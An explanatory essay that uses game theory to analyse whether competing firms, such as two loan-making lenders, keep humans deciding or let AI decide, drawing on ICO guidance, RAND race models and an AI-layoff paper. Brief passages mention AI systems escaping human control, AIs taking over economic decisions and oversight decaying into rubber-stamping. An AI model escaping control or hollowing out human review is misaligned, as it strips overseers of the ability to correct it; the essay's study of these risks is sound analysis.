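# Keeping humans in the loop as a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or an evolutionarily stable strategy

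## The choice between human control and full automation, and the games used to describe it

Organisations that use artificial intelligence to make decisions can keep a person in charge of each decision, with the AI as an adviser, or let the AI decide. Employers face this choice when they screen job applicants, and armed forces face it with drones that can pick their own targets. Their competitors usually face the same choice, and once one of them drops its human reviewers and gets faster, keeping one's own becomes a greater disadvantage. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers simple models of such situations. Two of them, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, often appear in writing about AI competition, and they lead to different conclusions about whether mutual restraint can last by itself. A third idea, the evolutionarily stable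 strategy, comes from biology and concerns whether a practice that is common in a population can persist when a few members do otherwise.

Suppose two rival firms, Lender A and Lender B, make loans to small businesses. At each, an AI system reads every application and recommends an answer, and a loan officer then decides, which takes about two days. Either lender could remove its officers and reply in a minute. It would save their salaries and win applicants who don't want to wait, but it would lose the officers' ability to catch mistakes, such as approving an application with forged invoices or rejecting a sound bakery with strange-looking accounts. Some of the damage from these mistakes would also fall on the other lender, for instance if a wave of bad loans frightened investors away from both. In this game, restraint means keeping officers who really decide, and automating means letting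 the AI decide alone.

### What counts as restraint

A lender that keeps all its loan officers has still automated its decisions if the officers only approve what the system proposes. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has had to define this distinction for hiring, because British law requires extra safeguards for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a person's involvement is meaningful only if they can influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The text is part of a March 2026 report for which the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

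Most of those employers thought their tools merely supported decisions, but the evidence the ICO saw indicated that the employers were using them to make decisions. In one case, the tool marks each candidate green, amber or red. The manager was trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicks the button every time. The same manager can therefore show restraint by reviewing some candidates and automate the rejection of others, so calling a whole firm "restrained" is a simplification.

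Reviewers can drift into rubber-stamping without anyone choosing it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, weakens the abilities a supervisor needs. People accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, stop paying attention after a long run of approvals, and lose the expertise that would let them step in. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), involving a person in every decision is the strongest and slowest form of control, and it turns into rubber-stamping as the load rises. The same work describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files with or without an algorithmic risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and they anchored on the number. One remedy is to have reviewers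 commit to a judgement before they see the recommendation, though this takes more time.

Figures from the AI developer Anthropic point the same way. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding tool approve 97% of its permission requests, and that business customers who replaced manual approval with an automatic check ship about 25% more code changes. This evidence is suggestive at best, because most of the requests were probably harmless and the customers who switched may already have been the busier ones.

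If a lender's officers rubber-stamp the AI's decisions, the lender pays their salaries but gets the same decisions as it would under full automation. It may also look restrained to its rival and to regulators, which is one reason to keep this arrangement. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking whether review is real by looking at the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, and whether they were able to change outcomes.

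A game with only two moves, human control and full automation, leaves out the supervisor who lets the machine make most decisions but could stop any of them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgement, is not an overseer, while someone who watches an automated process and can step in may oversee it better.

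### Four payoffs and one table

Each lender has two moves, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows invented payoffs for each outcome, with A's listed first. A payoff covers everything the lender cares about, including profit, legal exposure and its share of the damage from bad decisions.

| | B restrains | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | R, R (6, 6) | S, T (2.6, 7.4) |
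| **A automates** | T, S (7.4, 2.6) | P, P (5, 5) |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains these standard letters. R is the "reward" each lender gets when both cooperate, which here means that both restrain. T is the "temptation" payoff to a lender that automates alone. P is the "punishment" each gets when both automate, and S is the "sucker" payoff to a lender that restrains alone. The table assumes that the two lenders are alike, so the same four letters apply to both.

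A best response is the move that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. If B restrains, A gets 6 by restraining and 7.4 by automating. If B automates, A gets 2.6 by restraining and 5 by automating. Automating is A's best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant strategy, meaning a move that is best whatever the others do. Since the lenders are alike, automating is dominant for B as well. Both therefore automate and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both restrained.

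A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual automation is an equilibrium because a lender that brought its officers back by itself would see its payoff fall from 5 to 2.6. Either lender could leave mutual restraint and raise its payoff from 6 to 7.4 by automating, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium can therefore be stable even if it is bad for the people in it. *Game Theory*, a chapter in the online textbook AI Safety Book, uses this point to explain why AI races might continue even if every party agrees that they risk catastrophe. It also describes a possible end to a corporate race, in which AIs make all the important decisions in the economy and humans can no longer steer it.

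### Five games

If the lenders choose only once, changing the four payoffs produces a different game only if it changes their order. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, names two differences between payoffs that mostly determine which game it is. "Greed" is T − R, the gain from automating against a restrained rival. "Fear" is P − S, the loss a lender avoids by automating when its rival has automated. In the table above, greed is 1.4 and fear is 2.4.

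| Game | Payoff order | Nash equilibria (without randomising) | The lenders' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both automate | Each does better without officers whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither had dropped them. |
| Stag hunt | R > T, P > S, R > P | Both restrain; both automate | Each wants to keep its officers if the other does, and to drop them if the other has. |
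| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One automates, the other restrains | Each would like to automate alone, but two automated lenders would wreck the market, so whoever faces an automated rival keeps its officers. |
| Harmony | R > T, S > P, R > P | Both restrain | Officers are worth their cost whatever the rival does. |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Both automate | Both lenders prefer a market in which neither has officers. |

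In four of the games, both lenders prefer mutual restraint to mutual automation. Of these, the prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear, the stag hunt has only fear, chicken has only greed, and harmony has neither. In deadlock, both lenders prefer mutual automation. The political scientist Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, defines harmony and deadlock more loosely. He calls a situation harmonious if a player would rather cooperate alone than defect alone, and deadlocked if even one player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

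The prisoner's dilemma dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher were working at the RAND Corporation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they wanted to know whether people would learn to reach a Nash equilibrium, and persuaded two colleagues to play the game a hundred times. The players did not settle into constant defection. John Nash, who commented on a draft, replied that this was not evidence of what would be rational in a single round. Albert Tucker later added the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. In the story, two suspects sit in separate cells, and each gets a better deal by confessing, whatever the other does.

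The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Hunters can bring down a stag only together, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, used the hunt to show why states fail to realise their common interests, whereas Oye reads Rousseau as illustrating how people could cooperate for as long as a passing need lasted. The game has two equilibria, so it supports both readings. Hunters who cannot guess what the others will do may well choose the hare, particularly if it is "risk-dominant", meaning the better choice against a partner equally likely to hunt either animal.

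### Why the label matters

Suppose both lenders promise to keep their officers. In a prisoner's dilemma, each gains by breaking the promise, even if it is certain that the other will keep it, because a lender earns more by automating whatever its rival does. A lender can work this out without knowing its rival's payoffs. The promise therefore needs enforcement, such as an inspector with the power to fine.

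In a stag hunt, each lender wants to keep its own officers as long as it is confident that the other's officers really make the decisions. A way to check each other's records might therefore be enough for both to keep the promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics of the prisoner's dilemma think the stag hunt is the better model of cooperation that is hard but possible. They argue that if cooperation is never an equilibrium, the "problem" of achieving it has no solution.

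In harmony, the lenders don't need the promise because each would keep its officers without it. In deadlock, neither lender wants what the promise would secure. Borrowers might still want the officers back, and a government might insist on it, but it would then be overruling both lenders rather than helping them reach an outcome they both prefer.

In Chicken, assurance by itself backfires, because a lender that is sure of its rival's restraint does best to automate. Each lender also has a reason to commit early. In the original story, two drivers head straight at each other, and Clifton describes how each would like to be the first to throw out the steering wheel where the other can see it. A lender could make a similar commitment by publicly dismissing its officers and closing their offices.

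Observers who see only how players behave can easily pick the wrong game. Oye relays Harrison Wagner's warning that scholars applied the famous games too quickly. Scholars first need to check whether states in conflict have any common interest, and whether states that cooperate were tempted not to. Similarly, two lenders that both dismiss their officers may be stuck in a prisoner's dilemma, or both may prefer that outcome. A lender that keeps its officers may never have been tempted to dismiss them.

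### Models made for other choices

Few of the published models are about whether a human or a machine makes the decision. In most, a developer chooses between careful and fast work on AI, or between pausing and racing to build something more powerful. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theoretic scenarios for testing language models, is typical in treating capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. One of its prisoner's dilemmas comes close to the question of human control. A defence minister has prototype drones that can find and kill without human confirmation, and must choose between verifiable limits and rapid deployment while a rival state makes the same choice. But a treaty could limit the number of such drones without returning any of them to human control.

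*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) is closer to the lenders' case. Its players are people who can delegate to an AI or verify its output. Delegating is in each person's interest, but without communication and institutional norms, the result is a prisoner's dilemma that degrades their shared standards of knowledge. Unlike the lenders, though, these players are individual users rather than competing firms. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) does model competing firms, which automate more than they would if they acted together, but the harm comes from workers' lost income and spending.

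Applying the other models to human control therefore requires assumptions. Treating "a person decides" as the safe choice assumes that the person makes the slower way safer. If the loan officers catch nothing, keeping them adds two days and prevents no harm, so a model of safety against speed does not describe them. Treating "a person decides" as a pause assumes more, because a laboratory that pauses stops building, while a lender with officers keeps lending, only more slowly. The pausing models apply only if removing the officers brings a decisive lead and a shared danger similar to those the models attach to building the more powerful system.

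## Which payoffs make it profitable to automate alone

The payoffs in the lenders' table come from putting invented numbers into a model of a different race. In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) asked when two countries, such as the United States and China, would rush to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses a "baseline" pace or an "accelerated" one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. They choose once, at the same time, and exactly one of them gets AGI first.

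The payoffs have four parts:

- A is the prize for the country that gets there first.
- B is the prize for the other country, which can still adopt the technology later.
- x is the chance that the slower country comes first when only one accelerates. It is below one half. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance.
- c is the shared harm, the expected damage that falls on each country once either of them accelerates.

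Expected damage is the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. A c of 4 could therefore mean a 40% chance of losing 10 or a 4% chance of losing 100, which are equivalent in the model.

This model can be applied to human control by treating restraint as the baseline pace and automating as the accelerated one. Like any model of safety against speed, it fits only if human decisions are slower and prevent harm, and here the harm must be one that would reach both players. For the lenders, A is the larger share of the market and B is the smaller. If the loan officers caught no mistakes, c would be zero. If they caught mistakes without taking extra time or losing customers, x would be one half.

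The drone scenario in *GT-HarmBench* also has a prize and a harm. The prize is a decisive edge in the air for a state that accelerates alone, and the harm is a constant risk of misfires and miscalculation. Calling the scenario a prisoner's dilemma assumes that the edge is worth more to a state than its share of the expected damage.

### The test

Let A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2. A lender that automates alone then has an 80% chance of the larger prize and a 20% chance of the smaller one, so its expected payoff is 8.4 before subtracting the harm. The same arithmetic gives the other payoffs.

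| One lender's payoff | Formula | Low harm (c = 1) | High harm (c = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R: both restrain | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| T: it alone automates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| P: both automate | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 2 |
| S: it alone restrains | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 2.6 | −0.4 |

Automating alone pays if T is greater than R. Subtracting R from T leaves (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c, so the test is whether

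(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the racing gain. Automating alone raises a lender's chance of coming first from 50% to 80%, and coming first is worth 8 more than coming second, so the racing gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. In the low-harm example, this is more than the harm of 1, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the high-harm example, it is less than the harm of 4, so the payoff of a lender that automates alone drops from 6 to 4.4, and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Mutual automation is an equilibrium in both examples, but mutual restraint is an equilibrium only in the high-harm one.

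The automating lender weighs only its own share of the harm. In the low-harm example, Lender A gains 1.4 by automating alone and Lender B loses 3.4, of which 2.4 is lost prize money and 1 is harm, so together they are 2 worse off. The race only moves prizes from one lender to the other, so automating alone always lowers their combined payoff by 2c, even when the lender that automates gains.

### Prizes, speed and salaries

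The prizes affect the test only through the gap between them. If the market grows and both prizes rise by 5, the temptation to automate alone stays the same. If only B rises, from 2 to 7, because most borrowers stay with the bank they know, the racing gain falls to 0.9. That is less than the c of 1 in the low-harm example, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium.

Automating alone can raise a lender's chance of coming first by at most one half, from one half to certainty, so the racing gain can never exceed half the gap between the prizes. In these examples, that limit is 4. If the shared harm is 4 or more, automating alone is not profitable, however much faster it makes the lender.

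The racing gain shrinks as x approaches one half. With c = 1, it is smaller than the harm when x is above 0.375. At one half, a lender that dismissed its officers would win no more often than before and would still suffer the harm. The incentive to automate alone therefore depends heavily on how well people working with AI perform against AI working alone.

Experiments give a rough guide to these payoffs. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled experiments with generative AI and found that people working with AI did better than people alone. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the human-AI teams did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.35 standard deviations. Results differ greatly between kinds of task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the same researchers' 2024 analysis, in which teams did better than the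 human alone where the human was stronger than the AI (by 0.46 standard deviations), and worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger (by 0.54).

This suggests that x is well below one half for tasks the AI already does better, and close to or even above one half for tasks people do better. It doesn't give a value for x. The experiments mix speed with accuracy and creative quality, and a lender makes thousands of decisions, so a small average disadvantage could add up to a near-certain loss of the race. How the lender divides the work may also matter. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where humans and AI handled different subtasks, though they treat this as a pattern to test, not proof of a cause.

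The same results may also weaken the case for restraint. If the AI alone makes fewer mistakes than the AI with a loan officer, keeping the officer may not prevent harm at all. The case for restraint would then have to rest on rare and costly failures, such as a type of fraud that the AI misses thousands of times before anyone notices. Short experiments are unlikely to capture such failures.

The model leaves out the salaries a lender saves by dismissing its officers. A country that accelerates gains only a better chance of the larger prize, but a lender that automates gets this saving whether or not it wins any customers. Suppose the saving is worth 1.5 to each lender that automates. In the low-harm example, T rises to 8.9 and P to 6.5, while R stays at 6. Both lenders now prefer mutual automation to mutual restraint, so the game is a deadlock. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only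 if the shared harm is larger than the saving but smaller than the saving and the racing gain combined.

### When the rival has already automated

A lender facing an automated rival gets P if it also automates and S if it keeps its officers. Both payoffs include the harm c, so it cancels when S is subtracted from P, leaving the racing gain, (0.5 − x)(A − B). Automating is therefore the best reply to an automated rival, however large the harm is. If c were 1,000, the lender would get −994 by automating and −996.4 by keeping its officers, so automating would still leave it 2.4 better off.

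Raising the harm can therefore remove the greed (T − R), which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but it does not change the fear (P − S).

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this the cancellation effect and draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from it than Abraham and colleagues do. In Tan's model, two players decide when to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays for the investment and takes nearly all the value if the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer the same ruin. A player deploys as soon as leading is better than following.

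Suppose the system would be worth 6, deploying it costs 1, it has an even chance of being safe, and each player would lose 10 in a catastrophe. The leader expects 3 − 5 − 1 = −3. The follower gets no prize and expects −5, so each player would rather lead, even at an expected loss. If each player would lose 100 instead, the leader would expect −48 and the follower −50, and the difference would still be 2. Tan calls the range of values where players prefer to lead at an expected loss the "suicide region". The region widens as the possible loss grows, because more deployments become unprofitable on average while players remain just as willing to lead.

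This is compatible with the finding that a large enough harm makes mutual restraint stable, because the two models cover different situations. Tan writes that Abraham and colleagues describe the time before a race begins, when both players can still choose restraint, while Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given. Tan's result depends on neither player being sure that the other will wait. In the example above, a player with that assurance would get 0 by waiting and −3 by deploying, and so would wait.

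Applying the cancellation effect to human control also requires the strong assumption that keeping one's own humans in the loop gives no protection against the harm. That may be roughly true of an AI system that escapes everyone's control, but it is less true of the lenders. If B automates and A does not, A shares in the panic when B's loans go bad, but A's own loans are still sound. Suppose bad loans cost an automated lender 3 on its own books, on top of the shared harm. That outweighs the racing gain of 2.4, so restraint becomes the better reply even to an automated rival.

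Tan's two remedies change the same quantities. Holding the deployer liable for damage adds a cost that a restrained player avoids, and sharing the prize with the loser narrows the gap between A and B.

### Harm that grows with each automated player

The harm cancels out only because the model assumes that one automated player causes as much harm as two. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among their model's limitations and note that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

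*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models two players who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. A player gains 1 by starting the process. Each start also does expected damage r to both players, so if both start, each faces expected damage of 2r.

If r is 1/4, starting is dominant, and both players do better when both start than when neither does. If r is 3/4, starting is still dominant, but both would do better if neither started, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If r is 3/2, starting makes a player worse off whatever the other does, so restraint is dominant.

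Conitzer then assumes that a second start adds no damage. He compares this to two tenants of a house that may be so flammable that one tenant's candle is enough to burn down both apartments. This assumption makes the game a stag hunt at r = 3/2. A tenant whose neighbour already lights candles may as well light some too, because holding back would not make the house any safer. He thinks self-improving AI probably falls between the two cases.

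Conitzer's players decide whether to start a process, not whether a human makes decisions. Applying his point to the lenders means assuming that each lender without officers makes its own bad loans, which add to the other's. The table uses this assumption for the high-harm example, where one automated lender causes a harm of 4.

| Harm to each lender if both automate | P | S | Best reply to an automated rival | Game |
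|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the second adds nothing) | 2 | −0.4 | Automate | Stag hunt |
| 6 (the second adds half as much) | 0 | −0.4 | Automate | Stag hunt |
| 8 (the second adds as much again) | −2 | −0.4 | Restrain | Harmony |

Restraint becomes the best reply to an automated rival once the harm added by the second lender exceeds the racing gain of 2.4. In the high-harm example, that threshold is 60% of the harm caused by the first lender. In the low-harm example, even if the second lender causes as much harm as the first, it adds only 1. P, the payoff when both automate, then falls from 5 to 4, which is still above the 2.6 for restraining alone, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma.

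If the second automated lender does more damage than the first, the game can also become chicken. Suppose one automated lender causes a harm of 2 and two together cause 5, because investors can tolerate one reckless lender but not two. Then T is 6.4, R is 6, S is 1.6 and P is 1.

The original model cannot produce a game of chicken at any positive c, because chicken requires greed without fear, and greed in that model is always smaller than fear. Making the slower country more likely to win and the second prize larger than the first does not change this, although Abraham and colleagues suggest in their appendix that it could. The two reversals cancel, so the racing gain is positive again and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

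The right assumption depends on the danger. The harm from ordinary bad loans probably adds up, since each lender makes its own. It would add up less if both lenders used the same AI system and investors fled at the first sign of its blind spot. For a system that could escape human control, one escape might do nearly all the damage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND analysis, also finds that the treatment of risk matters. Its model of the United States and China begins as a prisoner's dilemma in which each sabotages the other, and adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

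### When coming first is no advantage

Abraham and colleagues name several other ways their assumptions could fail, including that the second mover may have the advantage. A lender that waits could copy its rival's system after the rival has paid for the early mistakes. If the prizes in the low-harm example were swapped, so that coming first was worth 2 and coming second 10, automating alone would yield 2.6 and restraining alone 7.4. Restraint would be dominant, and each lender would hope the other automated first.

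Accidents could have a similar effect. Abraham and colleagues suggest that rushing might cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls the faster country. If an automated lender were likely to face a scandal and a suspended licence, the slower lender might have a 60% chance of winning. The racing gain would then be −0.8, and restraint would be dominant at any positive level of harm.

Speed may also turn out not to raise the risk. In that case c = 0 and automating is still dominant, but each lender gets 6 whether both automate or both restrain, so the lenders have no shared reason to want the officers back.

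The prizes and the harm may also be linked, since a more capable AI system might both win more customers and do more damage when it fails. If the prizes and the harm all doubled, the game would stay the same, because both sides of the test would double. If the harm grew faster than the gap between the prizes, a prisoner's dilemma would eventually become a stag hunt. But better systems could also lower x by leaving the human reviewer further behind, which would push the game toward a prisoner's dilemma.

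The model also assumes that the two players are equal, agree about the dangers and choose only once. Abraham and colleagues study a repeated version too, in which restraint can benefit players as the game goes on.

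## Competing firms and the prisoner's dilemma

Ordinary cost-cutting can create a prisoner's dilemma, even without a race for a prize. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas model firms that replace workers with AI because AI is cheaper. The firms share the resulting harm because laid-off workers have less to spend on what they sell. The model covers jobs but not who makes decisions, so it extends to human control only if handing decisions to AI also causes harm that spreads across a firm's rivals.

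### Savings and lost customers

Several identical firms sell the same product. Each has the same number of tasks, and it can give each task to a worker or to an AI system. Three quantities decide what happens:

- N is the number of firms.
- s is what a firm saves on each task it automates, which is the wage minus the cost of the AI.
- ℓ is the spending that all the firms together lose for each automated task.

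The size of ℓ depends on how much of their pay workers spend on these firms' products and how much of the lost pay they recover through new jobs or benefits. Suppose a task costs 1 in wages and 0.8 with AI, so s is 0.2. If workers spend all their pay on the firms' products and recover half of it after a layoff, ℓ is 0.5.

The firms share their customers equally, so they split the lost spending equally. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving but bears only ℓ/N of the loss, so it gains s − ℓ/N. If every firm automates, each one also bears ℓ/N of the loss caused by each rival. Its total loss is then ℓ per task, and its profit changes by s − ℓ.

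### Five firms and two firms

If one of five firms automates a task, it saves 0.2 and loses 0.1 in sales, for a net gain of 0.1. Each of its four rivals also loses 0.1. If all five automate, each saves 0.2 but loses 0.5 in sales, so each is 0.3 worse off per task than if none had automated.

Foreseeing a collapse in sales doesn't give a firm a reason to keep its workers. Suppose a manager knows that the other four firms will automate and that sales will collapse. Keeping the workers would leave her firm 0.4 worse off per task, while automating would leave it 0.3 worse off. If the other four kept their workers, automating would leave her firm 0.1 better off, while keeping its workers would leave it where it was. Automating is a dominant strategy because it is 0.1 better per task whatever the other firms do.

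Greed and fear are therefore equal in this model, because both are s − ℓ/N. Like Conitzer's model when each start adds the same damage, it never produces a stag hunt. Changing the number of firms can remove the dilemma, though:

| Number of firms | Lost sales borne by the automating firm | Its gain from automating a task | Change for each firm if all automate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
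| 2 | 0.25 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.19 | −0.30 |

With two firms, each bears half of the lost spending, which is more than it saves, so neither automates. Automating becomes profitable for each firm once the number of firms exceeds ℓ/s, the ratio of lost spending to savings, which is 2.5 here, so it takes at least three firms.

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when s < ℓ < Ns. Because s < ℓ, the firms lose when all of them automate, but each still gains by automating because ℓ < Ns. If ℓ is below s, every firm profits when all of them automate and the game is a deadlock, although the workers still lose their jobs. If ℓ is above Ns, it is a harmony game.

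### Automating more or less

Firms rarely face a choice between automating everything and automating nothing. In the full model, the first tasks are cheap to hand over and later ones are harder. If a firm automates a share α of its tasks, fitting the AI into its work costs (k/2)α² per task, where k measures the difficulty. The firm stops when the next task would no longer pay. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare the share each firm chooses with the share that would maximise the firms' combined profit:

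- Each firm's own choice is (s − ℓ/N)/k.
- The cooperative share is (s − ℓ)/k.

Both shares must lie between 0 and 1. When neither is at a limit, they differ by ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. The first share does not depend on the rivals' choices, so it is still dominant.

The paper illustrates these losses with an example of seven firms in which AI costs 0.3 and the wage is 1, so s is 0.7. Workers spend half their pay on the firms' products and recover 30% of lost pay, so ℓ is 0.35. With k set to 1, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, compared with 35% if the firms cooperated.

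That is too much automation for the firms' own good, but it isn't the all-or-nothing dilemma of the five firms. The saving is twice the lost demand, so if the AI were costless to fit in, the firms would do best to automate everything. There is still a prisoner's dilemma between automating 35% and automating 65%. The paper's profit formula gives these payoffs per task, measured against a market with no automation:

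| One firm's choice | Its six rivals automate 35% | Its six rivals automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| **Automate 35%** | R = 0.061 | S = −0.029 |
| **Automate 65%** | T = 0.106 | P = 0.016 |

Even the bad outcome, 0.016, is slightly better for the firms than no automation. They would gain from agreeing to automate less, but not from agreeing to keep every worker.

Workers enter the calculation of the cooperative share only as customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also consider a planner who cares about workers' income directly. With these numbers, a planner who gave one third of the weight to workers' income and two thirds to profits would allow no automation.

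Human control can likewise be a matter of degree. A lender could let the AI decide small loans and leave large ones to its officers. Two lenders might agree that officers should keep deciding some loans, but each would still have a reason to let its AI decide slightly larger loans than the other would like.

### More competitors and better AI

Each firm bears a smaller share of the loss when it has more rivals, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect the problem to be worst in fragmented industries that use very capable AI, and milder among dominant technology firms. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.*, reads this as an example of Marx's coercive competition, in which each firm does what it must to survive and together the firms undermine the market they all depend on.

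New firms entering the market usually make things worse for the same reason, with one exception. If a third firm joined the two in the example above, all three would automate and their profits would drop. At some entry costs, this prospect keeps the third firm out, so the workers keep their jobs in a market with little competition.

Better AI also widens the gap between the share of tasks that competing firms automate and the share they would automate if they cooperated. If an AI produces more per task than a worker, a firm that automates more than its rivals takes some of their customers. When every firm does this, none gains market share, but all automate more. The cooperative share doesn't change, because customers have no more money to spend and the extra output only lowers prices. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that customers get more for their money, which their measure of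 welfare leaves out.

Falling wages have the opposite effect because they make workers cheaper relative to AI. In the five-firm example, a wage of 0.9 instead of 1 cuts the gain from automating a task from 0.1 to 0.01. At 0.88 the gain disappears, so the firms keep their workers, who now earn only slightly more than the AI costs.

### Bargaining, basic income and a tax

A deal to restrain automation would leave all five firms better off, and even a partial deal would help. If three of the five kept their workers, each of the three would lose 0.2 per task instead of 0.3. But the two outsiders would break even, and any member could gain 0.1 by leaving. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms cannot easily check how much their rivals automate, and that a firm that has sunk money into automation will not readily undo it. They argue these last two points in words rather than deriving them from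 the model, in which firms choose only once.

Severance pay negotiated between a firm and its own workers narrows the gap, because it makes automation more expensive and gives laid-off workers money to spend. But it doesn't close the gap, because most of the lost sales fall on rival firms, which take no part in the bargaining.

A universal basic income fails in the model because everyone receives the same amount, employed or not. It raises total spending, but a layoff still removes as much spending as before. A tax on profits fails because it takes the same fraction whether or not the firm automates, so the more profitable choice stays more profitable.

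The remedy that works is a Pigouvian tax, which charges a firm for the loss each automated task causes other firms, ℓ(1 − 1/N). With five firms, the tax is 0.4, which turns a gain of 0.1 from automating into a loss of 0.3. In the seven-firm illustration, it is 0.3 and cuts the automated share from 65% to 35%. A legal limit of 35% would have the same effect on automation there. Either measure requires a government to know how much each firm automates. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll and purchasing records make this feasible, though they warn that a tax in one country could push the work abroad.

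Scott Santens, who campaigns for basic income, disputes the paper's verdict on it in the newsletter Forward Future. He accepts that the trap is real, but objects that a basic income defined as a constant could never have affected a firm's choice. He thinks a basic income would help laid-off people retrain, start businesses or hold out for a better job, and so recover more of their lost income. In the model, other payments, such as wage insurance, can already have that effect. The paper notes that its result does not cover every design of basic income.

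Whether a basic income would do this is an empirical question. Santens cites research that found Alaska's yearly dividend had no effect on overall employment and increased part-time work somewhat. This is evidence against the fear that people would stop working, but we can learn little from it about how much a laid-off worker would recover.

If he is right, the dilemma could end without automation slowing down. If workers in the five-firm example recovered 80% of their lost pay instead of 50%, the lost demand would fall to 0.2 per task and the firms would no longer be worse off when all of them automated. Yet each firm's gain from automating a task would rise from 0.1 to 0.16. Santens would be content with this, since he thinks the harm comes from tying income to jobs and wants automation to go as fast as it safely can. This outcome would not help someone who wants people to keep making decisions.

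### Whether the demand is really lost

The strength of the trap depends on ℓ, and some economists doubt that AI would destroy much demand. Brian Albrecht argued this a few weeks before the paper appeared, in Economic Forces' *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026). He was criticizing a widely read Citrini Research scenario, cited in the paper, in which AI layoffs cause an economic crisis. Albrecht points out that all output is income to someone. If wages fall, owners receive more, which they spend or save, and savings fund investment such as data centres. Prices also fall when production gets cheaper, which leaves customers with money for other things.

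Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider owners' spending. In the five-firm example, each automated task saves 0.2 and removes 0.5 of demand, so even if owners spent the whole saving on the firms' products, demand would still fall by 0.3. Owners' spending cannot replace the lost demand whenever the demand lost per task, ℓ, is greater than the saving, s, which is also when mutual automation hurts the firms.

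This answer covers only part of Albrecht's objection. The firm in the example pays its AI supplier 0.8 per task, and the model leaves out what happens to that money. If half of it came back as spending on the firms' products, lost demand would drop from 0.5 to 0.1, which is less than the saving, so there would be no dilemma. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a one-sector model understates the danger because layoffs in other sectors would also reduce these firms' sales. That is true, but income earned in other sectors can also return to them as sales, and a one-sector model can't show which effect is larger.

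The sign of ℓ is also uncertain. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, automation would create demand, and firms would automate too little because rivals would get most of the benefit. Albrecht gives the example of bank tellers, whose numbers rose after cash machines arrived because branches became cheaper to run. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this outcome is possible but unlikely, because past studies found that displaced workers suffered large and lasting earnings losses.

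A fall in spending would not prove that firms were caught in a prisoner's dilemma. In the economic model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), automation at the level firms choose lowers total consumption and the income of low-skilled workers, while high-skilled workers earn much more. Several assumptions together produce that result, including that capital wears out faster, and the paper warns against attributing it to weak demand alone.

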